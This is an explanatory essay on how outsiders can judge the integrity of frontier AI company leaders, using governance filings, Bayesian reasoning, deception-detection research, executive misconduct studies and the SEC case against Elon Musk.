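# What evidence outsiders can use to judge the integrity of those who control frontier AI

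## Who is being judged, by whom, and how evidence changes a judgment

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the companies that build them. A few executives, founders and directors at these companies decide which systems to train, how long to test them and when to release them. These decisions affect voters, investors and governments, most of whom have to judge whether the people who make them are honest without ever working with them. Anyone in that position is an outsider. A company's non-executive directors are partly outsiders too, because they sit on its board but do not work there from day to day.

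### Who holds control at the end of 2026

At three of the companies, founders hold shares with extra votes. Elon Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX, the rocket company that took over his AI company xAI in February 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), his Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. He has more than 80% of the votes; Tian (2026) puts the figure at nearly 85% in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*. Mark Zuckerberg has over 60% of the votes at Meta, according to the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but it belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold shares with extra votes.

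Anthropic's seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) report on the company's stock-market filing, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the directors. Its trustees, who in October 2026 included former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, hold no economic stake through the trust's share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

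No founder of OpenAI has votes of that kind. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. The chief executive, Sam Altman, sits on the Foundation's board. When the company adopted this structure in October 2025, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as virtually identical and said the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined OpenAI's board in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who votes on the Foundation's board but only observes the company's. In China, Liang Wenfeng and Yang Zhilin lead the companies they founded, DeepSeek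 and Moonshot AI, and Alibaba develops its models inside a large listed company.

### What integrity is, and what people confuse it with

Integrity here means telling the truth to those entitled to it, keeping commitments or openly withdrawing them, and acting the same way whether or not anyone is watching. A chief executive may refuse to tell a competitor how a model works or to answer a reporter's questions, but directors are entitled to a full account of the company's risks, as is a regulator with a legal right to ask. The public has a weaker claim to disclosure, but that gives no one the right to deceive it.

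Competence is separate from integrity, but admiration for a leader's competence easily turns into trust in his integrity. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2026) argues that an investor who believes Musk knows better than anyone how to maximize SpaceX's total value may still know nothing about how he would divide that value between himself and the other shareholders. The paper is about money, but its argument also applies to safety. A leader's record of building excellent systems is little evidence of whether he would report a dangerous test result that delayed the next system.

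Agreeing with a leader's opinions is no better a guide to his integrity. Within about five weeks in the summer of 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a detailed statement of his views. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found them converging on the same diagnosis and similar proposals for regulation. Someone who trusts a leader because he takes the risks of AI seriously would have to trust all three equally, and could not tell whether a statement was sincere or merely expedient.

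Portraits of AI leaders can lead readers to judge them by how likeable they seem. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) condenses a book by the journalist Kevin Roose into three characters: Amodei the survivalist, Altman the seller and Hassabis the tortured scientist. Most of this concerns motive and temperament. One item bears on integrity, the complaint from former colleagues that Altman tells different people different things, but readers of the column get it third hand. A reader who finishes the column warming to the scientist and wary of the seller is mostly responding to the roles the men were given.

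Even when the question is about honesty, people confuse different kinds of conduct. Suppose a chief executive tells a regulator that her company tested a new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and that the model passed. If she knows that nobody ran the test, she is lying. If the model failed twice before it passed and she mentions only the pass, her statement is true but leaves the regulator with a false belief, so it is a misleading omission. If a deputy wrongly assured her that the test was complete, she has made an honest error, though perhaps a careless one.

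Suppose the company had promised to run this test on every model. If it releases a model untested without saying so, it breaks that promise. But if it announces beforehand that it will stop running the test, and explains why, it has openly changed its mind, which is compatible with integrity even if the decision is reckless. It is harder to judge a company that attracts staff, investors and political goodwill with a promise, then openly withdraws it in the week when keeping it would first have required a sacrifice. The withdrawal deceives nobody, but if the leaders never meant to make that sacrifice, the original promise was a lie, and withdrawing it openly does not make up for that.

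These cases differ mostly in what the leader knew and intended at the time. An outsider usually sees only the statement and, later, the fact that contradicts it.

### What the public, directors and governments can see

The public sees what leaders say, what journalists find out, and what comes out in court, and most investors see no more than that. Stock-market listings have recently added to this evidence. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and each had to publish a prospectus, which describes a company's business, ownership and risks for buyers of its shares. Dina mentions a possible OpenAI listing in 2027. These filings are worth reading because false statements in them carry legal liability, but they have gaps. Bebchuk and Kastiel point out that SpaceX did not name the people who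 would control Musk's votes if he died or became incapacitated.

Directors can go further, because they can read internal papers, question staff and hire lawyers to investigate. In the invented case above, a director could ask for the test results and find the two failures. But a director may not ask, because management largely decides what reaches the board, and at some companies the person under suspicion chose the board. A majority of SpaceX's directors owe their seats to Musk's shares. OpenAI has tried to separate its overseers somewhat from the business. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practice across the company, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the business's board only as a non-voting observer. According to Transformer, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

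Governments have the strongest tools, at least in principle. If they have the legal authority, they can demand documents and question people under oath, with penalties for lying. They could ask the chief executive in the example who had shown her the failed tests and when, then ask the deputy the same questions. They can also set conditions when a company needs their approval. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent about a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware secured a term under which directors of the business may not weigh stockholders' financial interests on safety and security questions. Such a term governs conduct but gives the attorney general no direct knowledge of anyone's honesty. Much of what officials learn in such a review also stays confidential.

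### How evidence should move a judgment

All three groups face the same problem of inference but have different evidence. For simplicity, a leader counts as dishonest here if he or she would deceive people entitled to the truth when deception was advantageous, and as honest otherwise. Real people fall between these two types, but the simplification makes little difference here.

A judgment starts from a base rate, which is how common a trait or act is in the relevant group before anything is known about the individual. The next ingredient is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the leader is dishonest than if the leader is honest. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief, combines them most simply when the belief takes the form of odds:

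posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a hypothetical leader comes from a group in which 20% are dishonest. The prior odds of dishonesty are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Evidence then emerges that is three times as likely to come from a dishonest leader as from an honest one. Multiplying the prior odds by three gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3 in 7, or about 43%.

Counting leaders gives the same answer. Among 100 such leaders, 20 are dishonest and 80 are honest. Suppose the evidence turns up for 60% of the dishonest leaders and 20% of the honest ones. That makes 12 dishonest leaders and 16 honest ones, so 43% of the 28 are dishonest. The evidence more than doubles the probability that a leader is dishonest, from 20% to 43%, but most of the leaders it turns up for are honest because honest leaders outnumber dishonest ones four to one.

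A judgment depends as much on the prior probability of dishonesty as on the evidence. The table gives the probability of dishonesty that results from three invented priors and three strengths of evidence.

| Prior probability of dishonesty | Likelihood ratio 1 | Likelihood ratio 3 | Likelihood ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 91% |

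Evidence that honest and dishonest leaders are equally likely to produce should leave a judgment unchanged, however vivid it is, as the column for a ratio of 1 shows. In the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Musk cast himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Both honest and dishonest people would say such things in that position. The oath hardly helps, since no document could prove that a witness does not believe himself trustworthy. A specific claim would be stronger evidence. If a witness swears falsely that nobody showed him a certain report before a certain date, an email may surface that exposes the lie, so liars have some reason to avoid the claim.

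Ratios below 1 count in a leader's favour. If honest leaders are three times as likely as dishonest ones to volunteer an embarrassing test failure to a regulator, then doing so lowers the odds that a leader is dishonest from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 12, a probability of about 8%.

The ratios for different pieces of evidence can be multiplied together only if the pieces are independent. Two independent findings, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the invented leader's odds from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. If the second finding is a newspaper report repeating what the first witness told the paper, it adds almost nothing, and the probability stays near 43%. Counting a repeated story as new evidence is probably the easiest mistake to make about famous people, because stories about them are constantly retold.

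Nobody can look these ratios up for the heads of AI companies, so outsiders have to estimate them, and two careful people may disagree. Estimating them is still useful because it requires asking how often an honest leader would have produced the same evidence, which people tend to skip.

### How much proof a decision needs

Whether a 43% probability of dishonesty justifies acting against a leader depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If *H* is the harm of acting against an honest leader, *D* is the harm of failing to act against a dishonest one, and *p* is the probability that the leader is dishonest, then acting does less expected harm than not acting when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. This is true when *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *D*).

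The threshold for a criminal conviction is very high. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people go free than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, that makes *H* ten times *D*, so the threshold is 10 in 11, or 91%. Courts don't set a number, and they judge particular acts rather than general character, but that figure is roughly right. A dismissed chief executive loses a job rather than their liberty, so the threshold can be lower. If a board thinks wrongly dismissing a leader is about as bad as wrongly keeping one, its threshold is 50%, and the invented leader, at 43%, narrowly keeps the job.

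Granting someone power that nobody can later check or take back needs its own threshold. If misplaced trust would do twenty times the harm of misplaced caution, the power should be refused when the chance that trust is misplaced exceeds 1 in 21, or just under 5%. For the invented leader that chance is 43%, and it was already 20% before there was any evidence against him. Refusing a leader unchecked power is therefore not an accusation, and one who takes it as an insult has mistaken it for a verdict on his integrity.

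Tian would object that caution has drawbacks too. He argues that a controlling owner guards against an older danger, that a hired manager will have no stake in the company and nobody strong enough to restrain him, and he points to founders who used their votes to protect decade-long bets. Share prices offer some support for this. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing. But those returns go to shareholders. A leader could deliver them while misleading a regulator about a dangerous model, and the harm would fall largely on people who own no shares.

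Time, by contrast, increases the risk of dishonesty. Bebchuk and Kastiel ask whether investors can be certain that Musk, at 54, will still be a fitting leader at 74 or 84. They are asking about ability as much as character. When control is permanent, the relevant probability is that the leader, or whoever inherits the votes, will be dishonest at some point in those decades, which is higher than the probability that the leader is dishonest today.

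So the same doubt about a person should weigh more at some companies than at others. Fortune (2026) reported that only holders of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk, and that he controls those votes. If most of Anthropic's founders cannot agree on how to use their share, it votes in line with the public's. It lapses once their group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. OpenAI's Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, but Altman's return within days of his dismissal in November 2023 suggests that a board's formal power to remove a leader can be much weaker in practice.

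## What experiments show about judging honesty from manner and speech

Most people who have an opinion about an AI leader's honesty formed it by watching him talk in an interview, on a podcast or before a legislative committee. American courts likewise tell jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand." Psychologists have tested this method in experiments since the 1940s and found that people are bad at judging honesty this way.

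### How often people spot a lie

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 judges assessed the statements of 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, 16 people each make a statement lasting just under a minute, and half of the statements are lies. About 40 strangers, usually students, watch the recordings and decide which statements are true, with no training or equipment to help them. On average, judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

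So people judge 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If a viewer starts with a 20% estimate that a leader is dishonest, deciding from an interview that he is lying should raise the estimate to about 23%, and deciding that he is truthful should lower it to about 18%. Even these small changes are justified only if a dishonest leader would lie in that interview, and he may have no need to.

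People's ability to tell lies from truths shows up in averages over thousands of judgments but is of little use to someone making a single judgment, even though the effect is not especially small by the standards of social psychology. Combining the judgments of a million people who watch the same interview adds little, because they are all reacting to the same face and voice.

Seeing a speaker adds little to people's ability to judge honesty. Judges who watched video without sound did no better than chance, and those who read a transcript did about as well as those who saw and heard the full recording. A transcript of a leader's testimony is therefore almost as useful for judging honesty as a recording.

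Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which experts, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, assessed the same statements as other people. The experts were no more accurate at judging honesty. Across the wider literature, experts were somewhat more inclined to suspect a lie.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, compared the behaviour that makes people seem deceptive with the behaviour that actually accompanies deception, and found that the two matched closely. People rarely rely on the wrong cues, but the cues are weak because liars and truth-tellers behave much alike. Training people to read body language therefore can't help much. An impression of incompetence had the strongest correlation with being judged deceptive (0.59), so a leader who seems to have mastered his subject probably also seems more honest.

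In nearly all these experiments, half the statements were lies, a far higher share than in ordinary life. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind. It starts from the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that most communication is honest and that people believe what they hear unless something prompts them to doubt it. Because of this truth bias, people judge truths more accurately than lies, which Levine calls the veracity effect. Their overall accuracy therefore depends on the proportion of lies among the statements they judge.

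If 5% of statements are lies, someone who believes everything will be right 95% of the time without ever catching a liar. A long record of trusting people successfully is therefore poor evidence of being able to read them. At the same rate of lying, a judge with the average accuracy reported by Bond and DePaulo will be wrong about 94% of the time when they conclude that someone is lying.

### Why persuasive people are harder to judge

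In 2008, Bond and DePaulo published a second meta-analysis, on how much individual judges and speakers differ. Judges hardly differed in skill, and the best scored about as well as luck alone would predict in so large a group. Speakers differed greatly in how credible they seemed, whether or not they were lying. This affected whether a judge believed a statement more than any other difference between individuals.

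This is a problem for anyone assessing the head of an AI company, who has usually reached that position by persuading investors to commit billions and researchers to leave good jobs. Suppose there are 100 would-be founders, 20 of them dishonest, and investors fund the ten who seem most credible. If seeming credible is unrelated to being honest, about two of those ten will be dishonest, the same share as before, but all ten will come across well in interviews. The dishonest share could be higher, because an honest founder with an unconvincing manner may still raise money on good results, while a dishonest one with no results has to rely on manner.

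Talking to the leader directly may not help either. Judges who had talked with the speaker believed 65% of statements, while those who watched a speaker talk to someone else believed 56%. Experiments that compared the two kinds of judge directly found no significant difference in accuracy. A director or reporter who feels reassured after a private dinner with a leader has therefore learned little about the leader's honesty. Chief executives also usually prepare for hearings, and judges found it slightly harder to tell lies from truths when experimenters gave speakers time to plan.

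### Serious lies and familiar speakers

Evidence is mixed on whether lies are easier to detect when the speaker has more at stake. Students who lie to strangers in experiments risk little, whereas an executive who lies about a dangerous product risks ruin and might show the strain. When researchers varied speakers' motivation directly, judges were slightly better at telling motivated speakers' lies from their truths, but Bond and DePaulo found no such advantage across the literature as a whole. Speakers who badly wanted to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying, so a nervous but truthful witness may make a worse impression than a relaxed liar.

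Researchers have also studied high-stakes lies, including those told by murderers and during criminal interrogations. Bond and DePaulo report that detection rates for these lies also stay within a few points of 50%. In *Why Don't People Lie More*, students at the University of California San Diego recorded 200 videos, with each student giving one true and one false account of a news event. Speakers were rewarded for being believed and viewers for judging correctly, but the viewers still did little better than chance. The speakers had expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones. They overestimated how clearly the truth would show, and an honest leader might do the same before agreeing to a long interview.

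One apparent exception is earlier work, described in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), that used a language model to judge testimony from real trials with nearly 80% accuracy. But it is hard to know who really lied at a trial. Researchers who use such transcripts often infer it from the court's decision, in which case the software may be learning which defendants courts disbelieve.

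Familiarity with a speaker helps a little. In experiments that tested this, judges who had already seen the speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. Watching a leader for years may not help more than that, since Bond and DePaulo say that even long-term acquaintances score close to 50%. That claim is less secure than their main result because it rests on separate research, including studies of lies between lovers. Their meta-analysis excluded studies in which the speaker and the judge knew each other.

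A better criticism, which Bond and DePaulo make themselves, is that the experiments remove most of what people use to detect lies in real life. The judges have to decide on the spot, know nothing about the speaker's motives and cannot ask anyone else. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually say the discovery took days, weeks or months, and involved physical evidence or a third party.

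### Software and the wording of earnings calls

Software might notice patterns in speech that people miss. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies this way and found an average accuracy of 74%. This is much better than the 54% that people average, but the conditions were often easy. About two-fifths of the reports used fake reviews, and only 12% used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. Accuracy was about five points lower when researchers tested a program on a different dataset from the one used to train it, which is closer to judging a new executive. Newer language models did not improve accuracy.

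General-purpose chatbots do worse still. In 12 studies reported in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was at most 57.7% accurate, on statements about friends. For their 2026 paper, Markowitz and Levine had four language models judge 700 statements with and without access to the main writings on seven theories of deception. Accuracy was about 55% either way. The theories affected only how readily the models believed people. The models judged 32% of statements true under one theory and 88% under another. If someone asks a chatbot whether a chief executive is lying, the answer will probably depend heavily on how they ask.

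The research closest to the case of AI leaders uses earnings calls, in which executives present quarterly results and take questions from analysts. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, analysed 17,150 transcripts of chief executives' remarks on calls between 2003 and 2007. They counted a transcript as deceptive if the company later had to correct the results discussed. Only 274 transcripts (1.6%) met their strictest definition, which also required the US Securities and Exchange Commission to have charged the company or its executives with fraud or a material misstatement.

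Their statistical model then scored each transcript on 19 features of its wording. Deceptive chief executives used more phrases like "you know," more extremely positive words and fewer words expressing anxiety. Flagging the highest-scoring tenth of transcripts caught 25% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. The likelihood ratio was about 2.5, clearly better than a human observer's. But deception was so rare that only about 68 of the flagged transcripts (3.9%) were deceptive, while nearly 1,700 were not.

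A warning like this might justify a closer look at a company's accounts, but it isn't enough evidence to accuse an executive. Habitually enthusiastic speakers, who are common in the AI industry, would presumably trigger it often. Preparation can also make lies harder to catch. Investor-relations consultants told Larcker and Zakolyukina that management teams sometimes rehearse extensively for likely questions, which the pair thought would make lies very hard to detect.

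Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, later tested whether the wording of calls adds anything to what investors already know. They compared 109 calls that preceded a correction with 218 calls from similar companies, and measured how often a program gave the troubled company the higher score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.63 for the wording of the calls and 0.65 for public facts such as a company's size, losses and late filings. Adding the wording to the public facts produced no detectable improvement, though the sample was small enough to hide a modest one.

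A large language model did slightly better, at 0.67. The researchers had masked the company names, but when they asked the model to identify the companies, it got 66% exactly right. Given only a company's name and the date, with no transcript, it scored 0.65. A model asked to rate a famous AI founder's candour would very likely recognise him too, so its rating would partly reflect his existing reputation, which the user may already have counted.

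The most striking scores come from analyzing sound. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lie to me*, trained a program on recordings of 1,039 calls and reached about 0.9, while a checklist of evasive wording scored only 0.55. They attribute the difference to the way managers answer under pressure. However, the program predicted whether the company would give notice of a late filing within two years, and a company can file late because its accounting department is disorganized. The length of the call alone scored 0.71, so at least some of the signal probably has little to do with evasion.

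Now that SpaceX and Anthropic are listed, somebody will surely run their executives' earnings calls through such programs. But all of this research concerns financial reporting, where many corrections to accounts follow honest mistakes rather than lies. None of it tests whether an executive's speech would reveal a lie about a model's safety.

### Questions with checkable answers

If liars and truth-tellers naturally behave much alike, an interviewer can try to make them behave differently, which Hartwig and Bond favour. One approach is to make the interview mentally harder, for instance by asking for a story in reverse order, on the theory that inventing a story leaves less attention for other tasks. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which this approach reached 71% accuracy, against 56% for standard interviews. If it is equally accurate for lies and truths, the likelihood ratio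 is about 2.4, and a judgment of "lying" would raise the probability of a lie from 20% to about 38%. But the approach needs a cooperative subject, which a board's lawyer might be able to secure and a podcast host probably would not.

Asking for detail also helps. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity*, report that the total amount of detail is the best of the frequently studied verbal cues. Truth-tellers typically give more detail, but the difference is moderate. Judgments based on this cue alone are about 61% accurate, and practitioners often tell the researchers that they cannot use it. A related method, which is about 60% accurate, counts only details that could in principle be checked, since liars tend to avoid them.

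Opinions are harder to check than facts, because no document shows whether an executive fears the technology he sells. *Assessing lying about opinions* (2026) examines a technique in which an interviewer asks for a person's view and then asks them to play devil's advocate against it. An honest person gives their real view in the first answer, and a liar gives it in the second. The technique depends on people arguing better for what they believe. It may not work on chief executives, who have often spent years rehearsing the case for both danger and optimism.

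Comparing an answer with a record is much more powerful than any of these methods, which try to infer honesty from the answer itself. Markowitz and Levine name evidence and confessions as the two best ways to detect deception. But the question has to be specific. The chief executive in the earlier example, whose model failed a biological-weapons test twice before passing, could answer yes to "Do you take safety seriously?" and perhaps even mean it. She would have more trouble with "How many times did you run the test on this model, on what dates, and who received each result?", because a regulator could compare every part of her reply with the test logs and the company's email. It is better to ask before revealing which documents one has, because a liar who knows what they contain can fit her story to them.

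A contradiction doesn't prove a lie, since honest people misremember. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of dishonest executives and one in ten honest ones would give an answer from memory that the record contradicts. The likelihood ratio is 5. If the questioner sends the question in writing and allows a week to consult the files, the share of honest executives whose answers are contradicted might fall to one in fifty. If half of the dishonest executives still gave the false answer, the ratio would be 25, enough to raise a 20% suspicion to 86%. The advice to ask in writing and allow time to check applies to journalists as well as regulators. A journalist can't demand the logs, but if a lawsuit or a former employee later makes them public, anyone can compare them with a specific published answer.

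## Whether past misconduct predicts later misconduct

In the United States, court files and regulators' orders make much of a leader's past public, even if the leader declines every interview. People who have broken rules before are more likely than others to break them again, in some jobs several times more likely. Even so, most people with a record do not go on to commit fraud. A clean record offers little reassurance, because most corporate fraud is never discovered.

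### Executives who had broken the law

Davidson, Dey and Smith (2012), in *Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, tested whether executives who break the law in private life are more likely to falsify their companies' accounts. They started with 109 listed US companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused of accounting frauds begun between 1992 and 2004. They estimated every company's risk of fraud from its size, debt, share performance and volatility, and its chief executive's age. They then paired each accused company with the one in the same broad industry that had the closest estimated risk and no known fraud.

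Licensed private investigators searched federal, state and county databases for the executives' past offences. Speeding tickets, drink-driving, drug offences, reckless behaviour and domestic violence all counted if they came before the fraud. About 20% of the chief executives at the fraud companies had a record, compared with 4.5% at the other companies. Twelve chief executives at the fraud companies had committed one of the more serious offences, compared with none at the other companies.

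Davidson and colleagues found that 20% of the chief executives at 109 companies with fraud had a record, compared with 4.5% at 109 companies without it, a likelihood ratio of about 4.4. After allowing for financial performance and for how common fraud was in the industry, a company whose chief executive had a record was about 120% more likely to begin a fraud in the next year. The chance that the SEC would name the chief executive personally as a perpetrator was 647% higher, or roughly seven and a half times as high. These estimates rest on few people, because only about 22 chief executives in the first group and five in the second had records.

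Executives with records might end up at companies where fraud is easy. To account for this, Davidson and colleagues compared the chief executive and the chief financial officer at each of 75 of the fraud companies. An executive with a record was 42% more likely to be among those the SEC named. This effect is much smaller but more convincing, because the two executives worked at the same company under the same board.

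The SEC may also pursue people with records more readily. Davidson and colleagues therefore looked at how often a company exactly met analysts' profit forecasts or beat them by a single cent, which can be a sign of manipulated figures and doesn't depend on the SEC. Companies run by someone with a record did this in about 5.6 percentage points more of their quarters. This partly addresses the concern, but the main comparison still includes only detected frauds.

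The investigators also recorded whether executives owned a car that cost over $75,000, a boat longer than 25 feet or a home worth more than twice the local average. Chief executives with such possessions were no more likely to commit fraud themselves. But when the chief executive owned none of these, the SEC was 94% less likely to name other insiders for fraud, and material errors in the accounts were 41% less likely. Davidson and colleagues think frugal executives keep tighter controls. A founder's expensive possessions are therefore not evidence that he lies, but they may be a reason to ask who checks the company's accounts.

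Later work using a different measure of private conduct found a similar link. John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana reported in 2019 that companies were more than twice as likely to engage in misconduct if their chief executive or chief financial officer had used a website for extramarital affairs. Neither study shows that private misbehaviour causes fraud, but both suggest that whatever makes some people disregard rules in private also affects their conduct at work.

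### Financial advisers who offend again

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, had far more data, covering all the roughly 1.2 million financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. Advisers must disclose complaints, penalties and other events in 23 categories. Egan and colleagues counted six of these as misconduct, including criminal convictions, regulators' penalties and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award. They left out complaints that were still pending or that the adviser had defeated.

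In any one year, 0.6% of financial advisers got a new misconduct record. Advisers who already had a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to get a new one, even when Egan and colleagues compared only advisers at the same firm, in the same county and year. Their risk fell from 11% in the first year after an offence to about 4% in the fifth and 1.5% in the ninth, still more than double the average rate. The early figures may overstate repeat offending, because a single scandal can produce complaints over two or three years, but that is unlikely to explain the ninth-year figure.

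Egan and colleagues point out that American doctors face malpractice cases at a yearly rate of about 1%, similar to the rate of misconduct among financial advisers. But more than half of all doctors face a case eventually, while misconduct among advisers is concentrated in about 8% of those currently registered. A malpractice case is therefore weak evidence that a doctor is careless. The heads of large technology companies are probably more like the doctors, since almost anyone who runs such a company for long enough gets sued. An outsider should give little weight to the number of lawsuits against a leader, and much more to what courts and regulators found in those cases.

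The two sets of results conflict on whether a leader's record predicts misconduct by others at the company. Davidson and colleagues found no link between a chief executive's offences and fraud by other insiders. But at advisory firms where an owner or executive had a misconduct record, new misconduct by advisers was about 40% more common. One possible explanation is that these leaders had broken the rules of their own trade, which their staff could see and copy, whereas few employees know about a chief executive's speeding tickets. Firms with lax rules may also attract both leaders and advisers who are prone to misconduct.

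### What a record says about one person

Even when a record strongly predicts misconduct, most people with a record commit no further misconduct. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of chief executives commit fraud and that a record doubles the risk to 2%. Then 98% of chief executives with a record would not commit fraud. Davidson and colleagues' ratio of 4.4 would raise the risk from 1% to about 4%, and 96% would still not commit fraud. The real figures for advisers are similar. Five times 0.6% is 3%, so in a given year about 97 of every 100 advisers with a record acquire no new one.

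How a record should be used therefore depends on how much harm acting on it would do. A board choosing between two equally able candidates loses little by preferring the one without a record, and financial regulators look at such histories when they vet people for senior posts. But a policy of removing sitting chief executives for old convictions would, in the invented group, remove 49 innocent people for every guilty one.

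A record of misconduct may also justify closer supervision, which harms an honest leader much less than dismissal. Employers of financial advisers seem to have ignored some of this information. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of them found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more people with records of misconduct.

### How little a clean record proves

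In Davidson and colleagues' sample, about four in five chief executives of the fraud companies had no legal record, not even a speeding ticket. A clean record was almost as common among them as among chief executives of the other companies, with a likelihood ratio of 0.84. If an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a leader is dishonest, learning that he has no such record should lower that estimate only to about 17%.

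A clean record would be better evidence of integrity if the authorities caught most fraud. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimate that the authorities catch about a third. Their method relies on the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to search the old accounts for trouble. Journalists were also looking for similar frauds, as were short-sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 large companies that had used other auditors, counting only frauds that began before the scandal broke and came to light between then and the end of 2003.

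Suppose that both groups had committed fraud at the same rate, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients. The chance of catching a fraud in normal times is then easy to calculate:

detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

The best estimate of the detection rate was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. The assumption of equal rates looks reasonable, because earlier research had found Andersen's audits no worse than its rivals', and the two groups no longer differed detectably in 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. The assumption that the scrutiny exposed every fraud is less plausible, and if it missed some, the true detection rate is lower than a third.

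From this, Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year. *Fraud Power Laws*, a later accounting paper, cites an estimate that between 10% and 22% of companies misreport each year. Dyck and colleagues use "fraud" loosely, since their cases are mostly allegations that companies settled before any court decided whether anyone meant to deceive.

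A detection rate of one third makes a clean record weak evidence of honesty. Suppose that every dishonest leader has already committed one fraud, that the authorities catch a third of them, and that they never accuse an honest leader. A dishonest leader is then two-thirds as likely as an honest one to have a clean record, so a clean record lowers a 20% probability that a leader is dishonest to 14%. If only half of the dishonest leaders have yet had any reason to commit fraud, it lowers the probability to 17%. Hidden safety failures may well be harder to catch than false accounts, because auditors have examined accounts for generations. If every dishonest leader had hidden a safety failure and the authorities caught only one in twenty, a clean record would lower the probability from 20% to 19%.

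### The securities cases against Elon Musk

US securities cases involving Musk have led to two settlements, two jury verdicts and several rulings by judges, which deserve very different weights as evidence. The first case arose from a tweet on August 7, 2018, in which he said he was considering taking his car company Tesla private at $420 a share and had "funding secured". The SEC (2018) charged him with fraud the following month, alleging that he had not discussed specific deal terms with any potential source of finance.

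Musk settled two days later. According to the law firm Shearman & Sterling, he and Tesla agreed to pay $20 million each, and he gave up the chairmanship for three years but stayed on as chief executive. Neither Musk nor Tesla admitted or denied the allegations.

A settlement on such terms is weak evidence that Musk misled investors. Guilty and innocent executives both usually settle, so the likelihood ratio can't be far above 1. A guilty executive would want to avoid a trial that could expose him, while an innocent one might reasonably pay $20 million to keep his job and end the uncertainty. Dyck and colleagues add that insurance policies for directors and officers do not cover executives whom a court convicts, which gives both another reason to settle. Musk had turned down a similar offer before the SEC sued, and the Associated Press' *Tesla and Elon Musk to pay $40 million to settle SEC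 case* suggests that the fall in Tesla's shares may have changed his mind. The SEC's complaint is more useful than the settlement because it made a specific claim that someone could check, but it remained an allegation.

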